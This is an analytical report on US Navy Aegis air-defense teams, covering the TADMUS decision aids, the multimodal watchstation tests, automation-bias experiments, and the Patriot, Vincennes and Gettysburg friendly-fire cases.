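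### From the simulator to the ship

By the late 1990s, the Navy had less money and fewer people for training and wanted to do more training aboard ship. McCarthy and colleagues were developing a computer course on stress, teamwork and decision-making that sailors could take at their own pace, in schools or at sea. The course would cover the basic material, leaving instructors free to guide team exercises. It is unclear how widely the Navy used the finished course.

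Some current training resembles what TADMUS recommended. For example, the Aegis course for tactical action officers has teams practice in scenarios that gradually become harder. TADMUS may have influenced this training, or the Navy may have arrived at the same methods independently.

Every console in the TACT experiment showed the same clean picture, whereas the Gettysburg's team had unreliable identification replies and data links. A shared mental model helps if the picture is right, but if it is wrong, close agreement may make the mistake harder to notice. The experiment did not measure trained teams' ability to detect a false picture.

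The time scale also differs, because the TACT teams took their final tests immediately after training and the theses report no later test. Skills can last well in some jobs. *The 27th International Applied Military Psychology Symposium* (Collyer, 1992) describes a Swedish study of pilots who had not flown a particular military aircraft for between six months and twelve years. After intensive refresher training in a simulator, they generally flew very well, though some had to work much harder than pilots with recent experience. This suggests that refresher training could restore a TAO's individual skills. It is less encouraging for teamwork, because a ship's crew changes constantly and a new operator has no earlier practice with that team to recover.

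Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have generally found that team training improves performance, with clearer benefits from coordination training than from cross-training. The gains in TACT are more believable because they fit this pattern. But many of the pooled experiments also used temporary teams and short tasks, so it remains doubtful whether the results apply to teams that work together for months at sea. Researchers still call for more studies of working teams. David, Hoogeboom and colleagues (2026), in *Coordination Restructuring in Team Training*, write that teams in high-risk environments "require constant coordination adaptations", which a short task may never demand.

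The Gettysburg's crew failed to use forceful backup although the Navy had certified them in it. An experiment that tests teams within hours of their training cannot measure how often crews fail to use that training months later, on a ship with faulty equipment, tired people and a superior who seems certain.

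## Tests of new displays, decision aids and smaller teams

In the 1990s, Navy researchers tried changing the teams' equipment as well as their training, first to give the captain and the tactical action officer (TAO) a better display, and then to let half as many people run a ship's air defense. Teams did better with the new equipment on several measures. However, the published accounts describe no test in which the computers had faulty sensor data, as the Gettysburg's computers did.

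### A display for the captain and the TAO

The TADMUS laboratory in San Diego designed its decision support system to counter the errors that ten teams had made in its simulator. Hutchins and Kowalski originally planned for the system to hide tracks of no interest. But *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, reports that officers who tried early versions wanted the raw data before they decided to engage. The prototype let officers call up the data for any contact.

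The design also drew on a study of how officers in CIC work out what a track is. In Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, 87 percent of the exchanges on this question involved matching the track's features to something familiar. Another 12 percent involved building a story to explain the evidence. The display had parts for both kinds of reasoning:

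- **Track history** plots the aircraft's altitude against its range, along with the ranges at which it could hit the ship and the ship could hit it. An officer can see a descent without having to remember earlier readings.
- **Comparison to normal values** uses colored squares to show whether each of eight features fits a typical threat or a typical harmless aircraft.
- **Basis for assessment** lists the evidence for and against an identity, and what an officer has to assume to accept it.
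- **Response manager** shows each planned action as a bar on a range scale, from the earliest to the latest point at which it would work. Colors separate finished actions from those still to do.
- **Track priority list and alerts** ranks the contacts that need attention.

For track 4127, the basis for assessment might list the descent and the unanswered radio calls as evidence of a threat, and the civilian-style IFF reply and the lack of a radar signal as evidence against one. It would also list the assumption that the aircraft carries a weapon, which the TAO could check by sending a fighter to look.

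A revised version added an arrow showing whether a track is climbing or descending. Such an arrow might have helped on the Vincennes, where operators reported that the airliner was descending although the ship's recorded data showed it climbing.

### Eight pairs of officers

Morrison and colleagues tested the first version with eight experienced teams, focusing on the captain and TAO. Each team completed two scenarios with the aid and two without it, in varying order, for 32 runs in all. The scenarios were crowded peacekeeping missions near a coast, with many ambiguous tracks.

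| Measure | Result with the aid |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts the officers named early and midway through | More |
| Critical contacts they named late | No difference |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | More |
| Warnings, and locking fire-control radar on to tracks | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Fewer |
| Share of talk about critical contacts | No reliable difference |

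Five independent experts had chosen the critical contacts. Morrison and colleagues suggest that the officers did equally well late in a scenario because the dangerous tracks had become obvious by then. An early advantage is still useful because it leaves more time to respond.

They also argue that warnings may be a poor measure, because a commander with a good picture of the situation might rightly hold off on a warning to avoid provoking an aircraft. That is plausible, but if so, the result can't show whether the aid helped with warnings, and slow warnings were among the errors that prompted its design.

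About a fifth of all communications cleared up some uncertainty. With the aid, teams had less need to clarify a track's speed, altitude or radar signals. They asked just as often where a track was on the map or whether it had responded to a warning, because the aid did not help with either. This pattern makes it more plausible that the aid itself caused the change.

Observers checked once a minute what the officers were looking at, and it was the aid in 66 percent of the checks. The officers rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7. They disliked the comparison to normal values, and the designers dropped it. Morrison and colleagues could not measure the effect of each part separately, so other parts of the display might also have contributed little.

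This experiment is stronger than the TACT training study in one respect, because each team served as its own comparison. But the researchers judged the teams against experts' opinions and the rules of engagement, which is less direct than counting correct and mistaken shots.

The aid also changed the division of labor. The captain or TAO could read a signal's probable source on the screen without asking the electronic warfare operator, which Hutchins and colleagues count as an advantage. This saves time, but the operator loses a chance to say that the signal is doubtful. An officer who relies on the screen may also fail to notice a missing report, like one Eyer says got stuck in the Gettysburg's computers.

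A final TADMUS experiment was meant to test the aid with whole teams. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) describes a plan to compare eight six-person teams that had both the aid and special training with eight that had neither. The paper covers the experiment at its halfway point and gives no results. Because the same teams received both the aid and the training, even a clear improvement would not have shown how much was due to the aid.

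### The multimodal watchstation

The next project aimed to run air defense with half the people of an Aegis team. Martin, Campbell and Cannon-Bowers, in *Measuring the Impact of Advanced Technology on Manning Combat Information Centers*, cite an estimate that cutting 23 combat-systems sailors from each crew would save $1.3 billion across 32 planned ships over 35 years, or about $50,000 per post per year.

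Martin and colleagues warned against simply automating the easy tasks. People still have to monitor the automation and work out what has gone wrong when it fails, so they may have almost nothing to do on a quiet watch and too much in a crisis.

Glenn Osga and colleagues at a Navy laboratory in San Diego designed the multimodal watchstation, a four-screen console with touch and sound. Osga (2003), in *Human-Centered Shipboard Systems and Operations*, explains that operators of existing systems have to search the display for work to do. If they miss a change in a track, they may never start the task it calls for. In the full version of the watchstation, a "task manager" looks for these changes, and a radio query to track 4127 would go like this:

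1. The aircraft meets the conditions in a rule, and the computer adds a query icon to an operator's task list.
2. The computer drafts the radio message.
3. The operator selects the icon, which also selects the track and brings up the evidence about it.
4. The operator approves, delays or cancels the query, or passes it to a teammate.
5. The computer transmits the message in a synthetic voice and confirms that it has done so.

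The icon selects the track, so nobody has to hear a track number and enter it correctly. This removes one of the errors TADMUS researchers saw most clearly.

Osga's team had wanted the computer to assign tasks according to how busy each crew member was. In the version they tested, experts assigned the tasks in advance instead, mainly because a particular person had to listen to each radio circuit for replies.

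### Four people against eight

The researchers compared eight Aegis crews with eight watchstation crews. Each Aegis crew had eight air-defense members plus an air intercept controller. The Aegis crews worked on their normal equipment, aboard a ship in port or at a training site. Each watchstation crew had four members plus a controller. Six of the watchstation crews used a basic version of the console, and two used an enhanced version with all the decision aids.

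Freeman, Pharmer and colleagues (2002), in *Complementary Methods of Modeling Team Performance*, describe a scenario of about two hours with 25 contacts of interest. More of the contacts were threatening and ambiguous in the second half. Osga gives detailed results for one aircraft, track 132, which behaved more and more suspiciously and then attacked.

| Crews | Noticed changes in the aircraft's movement | Sent queries or warnings | Engaged the missile after the attack |
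|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, eight members | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Basic watchstation, four members | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Enhanced watchstation, four members | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

If the equipment and team size made no difference, a gap this large in queries and warnings would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times. But this was one of 25 events, and Osga may have chosen it because the contrast was striking. Nearly all the crews engaged the missile in the end, though the Aegis crews left themselves very little time to do so.

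The watchstation crews also missed fewer reports of new tracks, and the two enhanced crews missed only one between them. Experts rated everyone's workload from 1 to 7 and found that the smaller crews were not overloaded compared with the larger ones. Freeman and colleagues report that the smaller teams did as well or better on every type of measure, but give no detailed figures.

The raters knew which equipment each crew was using, and about a year passed between the two sets of tests. Osga calculated that standard statistical tests would need more than 20 teams, because the Aegis crews' results varied so much.

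A more serious problem is that the researchers changed the team size and the equipment together. They did not test eight people on the new consoles or four on the old ones. The experiment therefore suggests that four people with the new consoles can match eight with the old ones, but not that a smaller team is better in itself. Eight people with the new consoles might have done better still.

The choice of scenario also favored the watchstation. *A Comparison of Air Defense Warfare Task Performance* (Santoro and Kieras, 2005) reports that the project used one large scenario to guide and test the design. The rules that created tasks were fixed for that scenario, and operators could not edit them. On a real ship, these rules could go out of date, just as doctrine statements can.

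### Fewer handovers, fewer checks

A smaller team spends less time passing information around. In one of the computer models that Freeman and colleagues describe, a spoken handover takes four seconds. Three handovers take 12 seconds, during which a missile flying at 1,500 knots covers five nautical miles.

In the model, as few as five people could work faster than the original eight if the researchers redistributed the tasks. Four could match eight only if they also had more skill or better technology. Giving each operator more specialized work, with fewer tasks that a teammate could take over, barely slowed the team.

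These results favor small teams partly because of how the model works. It treats a handover as a delay, but on a ship, the person who receives a report may notice that it is wrong. Overlapping jobs matter most when somebody makes a mistake, so a model that mainly measures speed and workload will undervalue them.

A smaller team can lose fewer reports but miss more mistakes, as an invented example shows. Suppose each handover has a 5 percent chance of losing a report. Cutting the handovers from three to one reduces the share of reports lost from about 14 percent to 5 percent. Now suppose each reviewer has an independent 50 percent chance of catching a wrong identity entered by an operator. Cutting the reviewers from three to one raises the share of wrong identities that get through from 12.5 percent to 50 percent.

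In practice, extra reviewers help less than this if they all read the same display, and a team could lose several of them with little harm. Losing the only person who listens to the carrier's approach controllers would be much worse.

Talking helped more in another model from Freeman and colleagues' paper. Simulated operators who searched their screens between other tasks and could not speak to each other missed the most required actions. A simulated four-person team in which two members helped the others find and identify threats completed every critical action that the real teams had taken. Freeman and colleagues conclude that conversation mainly made up for changes people had missed on the screen, so a better display could free the voice circuits for harder questions.

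Santoro and Kieras simulated three operators with and without the task manager. Without it, even a team that spotted every change on the screen sent only seven of 12 queries on time, while the team with it sent nine. The task manager did not improve the handling of warnings. The team without it sent all ten on time, and the team with it sent nine. One likely reason is that the task list showed tasks in the order they arose, so an urgent warning could wait behind an older query.

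When the air-defense coordinator had to order each query and warning, the team sent only five of ten warnings on time, and the average delay rose from 117 to 185 seconds. Santoro and Kieras added this rule because real crews had kept their usual chain of command at the new consoles, which made the human tests of the task manager hard to interpret.

The researchers treat the chain of command as a source of delay, but they programmed the simulated operators to follow experts' rules correctly, so a supervisor could only slow them down. Real operators make mistakes, and a second person's approval matters more before a missile launch than before a radio call. It seems sensible to let one operator send routine queries alone and to keep a second person, preferably with different information, involved in the decision to fire.

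A task list could also narrow what operators look for. If no rule matches a strange event, no icon appears, and a busy operator may take the empty list as a sign that nothing is wrong, which is a form of automation bias.

### From the laboratory to the fleet

It is unclear which of these ideas reached operational Aegis consoles, since the accounts cited here don't trace any feature that far. Johnston and colleagues report that parts of the TADMUS display went into the watchstation. Osga describes the watchstation as a concept for testing features and refining requirements, not a product for ships. He adds that a 2001 Navy document on training for land-attack ships called for multimodal watchstations that let a team share tasks.

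Osga says crews seldom used many of Aegis's existing automatic functions, because those functions applied to rare events. The smaller team does not seem to have become standard, since Ziezulewicz reported 10 to 20 sailors on watch in CIC, though that figure covers more than air defense.

Osga blames the slow adoption of such designs on how the Navy buys systems. He says program offices often made human performance a side duty for someone low in the organization, and engineers thought of it as a matter of screen formats and colors. The Navy also set few measurable targets for how well people should perform with a new system. Osga designed the watchstation himself, and his complaints are about Navy practice in general. They do not explain any particular decision about Aegis.

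### Current AI decision aids

The Navy does not appear to have published results from any 2025 or 2026 trial of an AI decision aid with watchstanders in a ship's CIC or a naval CIC simulator. Public evidence therefore cannot show whether newer AI would let a smaller team work safely, or whether it would catch a mistake like the Gettysburg's.

Mullins and Fiore report the closest experiment in *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams*. Twenty-eight military personnel completed ten simulated combat missions, some with an autonomous aid that prompted them to switch tasks and allowed the team to reassign work. With the aid, they scored higher on "cognitive efficiency", a measure of performance relative to workload. But a team can score higher on this measure because the work feels easier, without identifying more aircraft correctly.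 A trial with a CIC team would also need to count misidentifications and mistaken shots, including those made when the aid has bad data.

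## Experiments on automation bias and supervisory control

Psychologists have tested what people do when a computer aid has bad data, though mostly with students rather than Navy crews. The participants do a simple kind of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automatic system, watches it and steps in when needed. Many show automation bias, meaning they rely on the system's output, or lack of output, instead of checking other evidence. The experiments help explain why Army Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. They explain the Vincennes and Gettysburg shootdowns less well, because some of those operators misread correct data or never saw it.

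### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) pointed out the irony that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave that person the jobs they could not work out how to automate. The operator ends up with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and mostly has to watch the system and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it fails. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates another irony from Bainbridge's paper, that operators matter more as control systems become more advanced.

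An identification supervisor could easily get very little practice at working out a track's identity from speed, altitude and the flight schedule. If the computers correctly label a hundred airliners in a row, the supervisor mostly practices agreeing with them. The supervisor will probably need the skill for a difficult track that the computers have mislabeled.

Watching for rare events is also hard in itself. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed targets. He had people watch a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and report an occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour. Because the task was simple and the equipment worked, the experiment isolated the effect of long watching, which the Fitzgerald investigators could not do.

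### Four functions and ten levels

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide the work a computer can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. The table applies this scheme to air defense. The names of the Aegis doctrines come from *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

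| Function | Task in air defense | What Aegis can do by itself | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Detecting | Opens tracks; "drop-track" doctrine removes apparent clutter from the display | A real aircraft disappears from the screen and nobody looks for it |
| Analyzing it | Identifying | "Identification" doctrine labels a track friend, unknown or hostile | The team accepts a wrong label |
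| Choosing an action | Recommending | "Auto SM" doctrine picks out threats and notifies operators to engage | An officer approves the shot without checking |
| Carrying it out | Firing | "Auto-special" doctrine fires unless someone halts it | Nobody objects in time |

Parasuraman and colleagues also use a ten-level scale. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. The middle levels matter most for Aegis. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6, the person has limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out, and at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person.

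Semiautomatic engagement is clearly level 5. Automatic engagement could be level 6 for a slow aircraft, if the crew can see that the aircraft is about to match a doctrine statement. It could in practice be level 7 for a supersonic missile that appears at 15 miles.

The scheme also shows why requiring a human to approve every shot gives only limited protection. If the computers have already labeled the track hostile and recommended engaging it, the officer is approving a conclusion that rests on automated work. The approval is a real check only if the officer looks at other evidence.

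Researchers distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In an **error of omission**, a person fails to act because the automatic system gave no alert, as when a TAO ignores an approaching missile because no alarm sounded. In an **error of commission**, a person follows a wrong alert or recommendation, as when a TAO fires at an airliner because the computer labeled it hostile.

### Eighty students and an imperfect aid

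Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes five studies by a group that worked closely with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier. In one, 80 students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centered, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red.

Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong directions on another six. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges and map were always right.

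| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, of the six the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directions followed, of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid improved the total score by five events. Students with the aid missed far more of the unannounced events than students without it, so ordinary inattention cannot fully explain the omissions. The commission errors are more striking because the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six wrong directions, and only one followed none.

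Whether the aid was worth having depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Subtracting the results for ordinary events from the totals shows that, on the 12 events where the aid failed, the unaided students got 11.83 right and the aided students got 5.64. The aid therefore reduced correct responses by about 6.2 on these events and increased them by about 11.2 on ordinary events. It does more harm than good if a mistake on one of the 12 events is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. In CIC, an ordinary mistake might be a late radio query, and an error of commission might be a missile fired at an airliner.

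The students underestimated the aid, judging that it announced about 81 percent of events when it actually announced 94 percent. Those who made more errors tended to agree that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map. Telling operators that a system is unreliable may therefore do little good if they still feel they can leave the watching to the system.

### Whether a second watcher helps

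A watch team seems protected against these errors because several people can notice a mistake. In another experiment, also published in the journal article *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), 144 students did a similar task, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. The experimenters told both members of each pair to monitor the instruments. The "pilot" used the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The "copilot" also had to do multiplication problems, which stood in for a real copilot's other duties.

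The pairs did no better than the individuals. Across all groups, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directions. If one person misses 31 percent of such events, two people watching independently should miss the same event less than 10 percent of the time, or about 0.6 events out of six. A difference that large would probably have shown up with 48 pairs, so the students in each pair cannot have been checking independently.

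Sharing a task can make each person try less hard. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. The copilots also had arithmetic to do, and a copilot who noticed a mistake still had to tell the pilot.

These conditions are fairly close to those in CIC, where the second person typically has other work, looks at the same tracks and does not control the firing key. The experiment is good evidence against adding people who see the same information, but it did not test a second person with different information, such as the carrier's approach controllers in the Gettysburg case.

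The experimenters also tried three kinds of training. One taught students that they could check the aid's directions, another taught them that they must, and the third taught them about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

| Training | Wrong directions followed, of six |
|---|---|
| Can check | 3.84 |
| Must check | 3.31 |
| Taught about the errors | 2.59 |

Only the lesson about the errors made a reliable difference, and students who received it still followed more than two of the six wrong directions. Adding the word "Verify" to every message on the screen had no effect. None of the measures reduced omissions, which makes sense for the on-screen reminder, since it doesn't appear when the aid fails to announce an event.

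This result suggests that a standing order to verify may not solve the problem. An operator told to "verify the track" may just look at the same symbol again, so it might work better to name the evidence to check, as in "Ask the carrier whether any aircraft are still up."

### How many missiles one person can supervise

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, has studied the related problem of workload. In 2007, she and Stephanie Guerlain published an experiment in which 42 Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent new targets. With 16 missiles, their performance and their awareness of the situation fell significantly. Cummings and Guerlain suggest that performance is likely to drop once a person is busy more than about 70 percent of the time.

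The participants were much closer to real operators than Skitka's students, but the experiment measured how much one person could handle, not whether that person would obey a wrong recommendation. It also concerned missiles attacking targets on land, so the figure of 16 does not transfer to Aegis. An Aegis supervisor can probably also manage several automatic engagements and then fail quite suddenly as more are added.

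In a 2004 paper on automation bias, Cummings argued against high levels of automation for time-critical military work in changing conditions, because no decision aid is perfectly reliable in such conditions. The argument is strong for identifying aircraft but weaker for defending against a sea-skimming missile, where a slow human decision can be as dangerous as a wrong automatic one.

### Nine thousand people and 236 cadets

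In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, on a task closer to air defense. Participants looked at a picture of an airplane for seven or ten seconds and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomized whether its advice was right.

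People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, and more often when the task was harder or the adviser was supposedly well tested. When the advice came from the algorithm, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

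The sample is large and varied, but changing an answer isn't necessarily a sign of bias. In five practice rounds with no time limit, participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers, barely better than chance. Because they were nearly guessing, they had good reason to take advice from an adviser with "extensive testing", and they could not have known that the advice was random. An experienced identification supervisor would have more knowledge to weigh against the computer's advice.

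In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. This appears to be the only experiment published in 2025 or 2026 that directly measures automation bias in a military sample.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds, and the civilians in 9.0 percent. Counting only rounds in which the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, based on a statistical model that adjusts for skill at the task, age, sex and background in AI. By either measure, the cadets made this error about half as often as the civilians.

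Kahn and colleagues also measured "algorithm aversion", the tendency to reject a computer's advice despite good reason to accept it. They report rates of 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for civilians, and conclude that people rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. That conclusion may be wrong. They describe the rounds they counted as ones in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the published total for cadets, 516, is close to the expected number of easier rounds with AI advice of any kind. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, which gives about 524. The civilian total shows the same pattern. The count of "rejected" advice therefore seems to include people who were right from the start and agreed with the AI.

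The finding about wrong advice is more secure, but it does not prove that West Point's training caused the difference. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77 percent in practice against the civilians' 52 percent, and the statistical adjustment may not fully account for this. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

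### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Army's Patriot, a ground-based missile system, has much the same operating modes as Aegis. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. In a third incident, friendly forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one. Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches in the war, so two of them brought down friendly aircraft.

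A British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The criteria for that classification were very broad, and the aircraft's IFF was not working. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and accepted the classification. This was an error of commission, and it began with criteria that, like the outdated doctrine statement in the earlier example, also fitted something harmless.

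John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for 35 years, blamed the crews' preparation more than the mode they chose. Breaking Defense quotes him calling an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". He also warns of a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and full, reliable automation. The F/A-18 shootdown supports his view, because it happened after the Army had introduced measures meant to put people firmly in control.

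According to the 2024 CSET report by Kahn and colleagues, the Patriot was in semiautomatic mode in some of these incidents, and a person confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track. The report also cites a 2005 review in which the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found a combination of human and technical failures. The panel faulted the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software.

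The Army's rules encouraged reliance on the computers. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics complained that its training relied on "rote drills" instead of practice in judgment. Automation bias is therefore only part of the explanation. An operator who uses automatic mode because the manual says to is following policy, and the remedy is to change the manual. Kahn and colleagues argue similarly in the cadet study that senior leaders are at fault if procedures tell people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

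### The contrast between Patriot and Aegis

In their CSET report, Kahn and colleagues describe the Army as biased toward the system and the Navy as biased toward the human. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. The Navy also warns sailors in training that equipment may fail. Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes to argue that the Navy's approach has its own dangers, since people can reject or misread a system that is working correctly.

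The comparison is useful because the technology is so similar, but two services and a handful of shootdowns are too few to isolate the effect of policy. Army crews also faced ballistic missiles, which left them very little time, and the 2002 guidance gives this as a reason for relying on automation. The Army and Navy may have chosen different modes mainly because they expected different threats. A fair test would compare friendly-fire shots per engagement under similar conditions, but no public data allow this.

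One piece of their evidence supports a different conclusion. They quote a 1991 Navy training manual to show that the service taught sailors to be skeptical of the equipment. The manual warns that IFF may be faulty and advises getting as many air units as possible on the contact. But it adds that if time is short and no correct reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." The warning about faults therefore doesn't affect the decision in an emergency, because a sailor who follows this rule treats a missing reply the same way as someone who trusts the equipment completely.

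The Gettysburg shootdown came a month after the CSET report and weakens the contrast further. A full team handled the engagement, and people made the decision to fire, as the Navy prefers. Investigators still faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on technology. The Navy's preference for human decisions did not ensure that people based them on anything besides the equipment's output.

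This does not mean the Navy should adopt the Army's 2003 approach. If the Gettysburg had been in automatic mode with a doctrine statement that required no valid IFF reply, the same fault could have caused the same shot before anyone could object. The Navy's practice at least left the team a minute or two to ask the carrier.

Montgomery wants crews to trust the automation more, and thinks their trust depends on whether they can predict what the machine will do and trace how it reaches a decision. The Gettysburg's new console operators could do neither with an IFF system whose failures nobody had told them about. But trust in the machine is too broad a goal for Aegis, because a good operator that night would have trusted the radar's altitude reading and distrusted the missing IFF reply.

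### What to call the errors of 1988 and 2024

Kahn and colleagues' CSET report describes the Vincennes shootdown as a case of bias against automation, and the later cadet study calls it algorithm aversion. Both state that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian but the crew did not accept this. The ship's recorded data did show a climbing aircraft with a civilian IFF reply, while operators reported a descending military one. But the operators had to work out what the aircraft was from separate readings, so they had no finished identification from the computers to reject.

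The inquiry's phrase about a distorted data flow suggests that some of the Vincennes operators misread or misreported raw data because they expected an attack. Confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes, describes this better than algorithm aversion, which requires a person to receive advice and discount it.

The Gettysburg is harder to classify, because different people had different information. The table compares the cases.

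| Case | What the equipment gave the operators | What the operators did | Closest name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | A wrong classification as a missile | Accepted it and fired | Error of commission |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Correct altitude and IFF data | Reported a descending military aircraft | Confirmation bias |
| Gettysburg, 2024: IFF | No valid reply, probably because of a fault | Apparently took this as evidence of a missile | Automation bias, in part |
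| Gettysburg, 2024: electronic warfare report, according to Eyer | Nothing, because the report got stuck in the computers | Fired without it | Equipment failure |

The Gettysburg team's response to the missing IFF reply comes closest to an error of commission, in which people follow a wrong instruction, because the team treated a false indication as true. The fit is imperfect, since a missing reply is not an instruction. An error of omission, in which people fail to act because the system is silent, fits less well because the team acted partly because of the silence. Using the commission label also means assuming that the operators had better evidence available. Those who did not know about the fault, and believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, may have reasoned sensibly from wrong information.

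Identifying the problem correctly matters because each one needs a different remedy. Lessons about automation bias could help a crew that accepts labels too readily, but they might make the Vincennes's error worse if operators became more likely to doubt a correct display. A clearer display of altitude would help a crew that misreads data. Neither remedy would help when a report never arrives. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of a US Federal Aviation Administration design standard, addresses part of this last problem by requiring an automated system to alert its user when it fails or degrades. A warning on every console that IFF kept failing would have helped the Gettysburg's new watch more than general advice to be skeptical.

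### Students in place of trained crews

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public by arguing that junior personnel do this kind of identification and that there was no reason to expect them to perform differently from civilians. The cadet study casts doubt on the second claim, since the cadets were better at the task and followed wrong advice about half as often. Experiments on civilians may therefore exaggerate how readily a trained sailor would accept a wrong recommendation.

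Training does not eliminate automation bias. Skitka mentions a parallel NASA study in which professional pilots in two-person crews also showed it. That study included no pilots working alone, so it cannot show whether the second pilot helped.

In other ways, the student experiments may underestimate the danger. Skitka's aid failed on 12 of 100 events, often enough to keep people somewhat wary. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), cited in the cadet study, found more automation bias when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If an Aegis function failed after working for months, the crew could therefore be less prepared than the students were. The students also had gauges that were always right, while the Gettysburg's team had no such instrument and would have had to call another ship.

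Neither the TACT experiment nor these studies put a junior operator in a real chain of command. The students and cadets could ignore the computer without contradicting anyone, but an identification supervisor who doubts a hostile label may have to contradict a captain who has already accepted it.

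## What officers report from the fleet

Officers who have stood Aegis watches have worked under conditions the experiments left out, including a real chain of command and the risk of killing the wrong people. They say they usually recognize a familiar situation and act without comparing alternatives. They want a person, normally the captain, to decide whether to fire. A captain who fought in the Red Sea says a ballistic missile may leave the crew less than 20 seconds to respond.

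### Decisions in 14 real incidents

The main study of how officers decide in real encounters is *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments* (Kaempf, Klein and colleagues, 1996). The researchers interviewed 31 experienced Aegis personnel about difficult incidents and asked what each decision was based on. In an earlier paper on the same research, *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993) counted 183 decisions across 14 incidents. Officers were working out what was happening in 103 of these decisions and choosing what to do in the rest.

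*Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance* (Klein, 1997) gives the shares in the table. The numbers of cases are calculated from the percentages.

| Question | What the officer did | Share | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is happening? | Matched features to something familiar | 87% | About 90 of 103 |
| | Built a story to explain the evidence | 12% | About 12 of 103 |
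| What should we do? | Took an action without deliberately evaluating it | 78% | About 61 of 78 |
| | Imagined how the action would turn out | 18% | About 14 of 78 |
| | Compared options | 4% | About 3 of 78 |

The 1993 paper gives the last figure as 5 percent, a difference of about one decision. Stories were rare, but in several incidents they were the key part of the decision-making. In one, an officer explained an unidentified aircraft's erratic flying by suggesting it was a lost helicopter looking for its carrier.

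Klein calls this way of deciding "recognition-primed". He and his colleagues first described it in fire commanders, who made more than 80 percent of their decisions in under a minute and said they were not comparing options. An experienced person recognizes the type of situation and so knows what to expect, which cues matter, which goals are reasonable and what usually works. If something violates the expectation, the person reassesses the situation. For example, a TAO who recognizes track 4127 as an airliner off its route expects it to hold its altitude, and should reassess if it descends.

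These figures describe how officers decided but don't measure how often they were right. Klein reports a chess experiment that gives some idea of how good first ideas are. Sixteen skilled players each looked at four positions in which grandmasters had awarded points to about one in six legal moves. The first move a player considered had earned points in 41 of 64 cases. Experience made first ideas far better than chance, but about a third were still poor.

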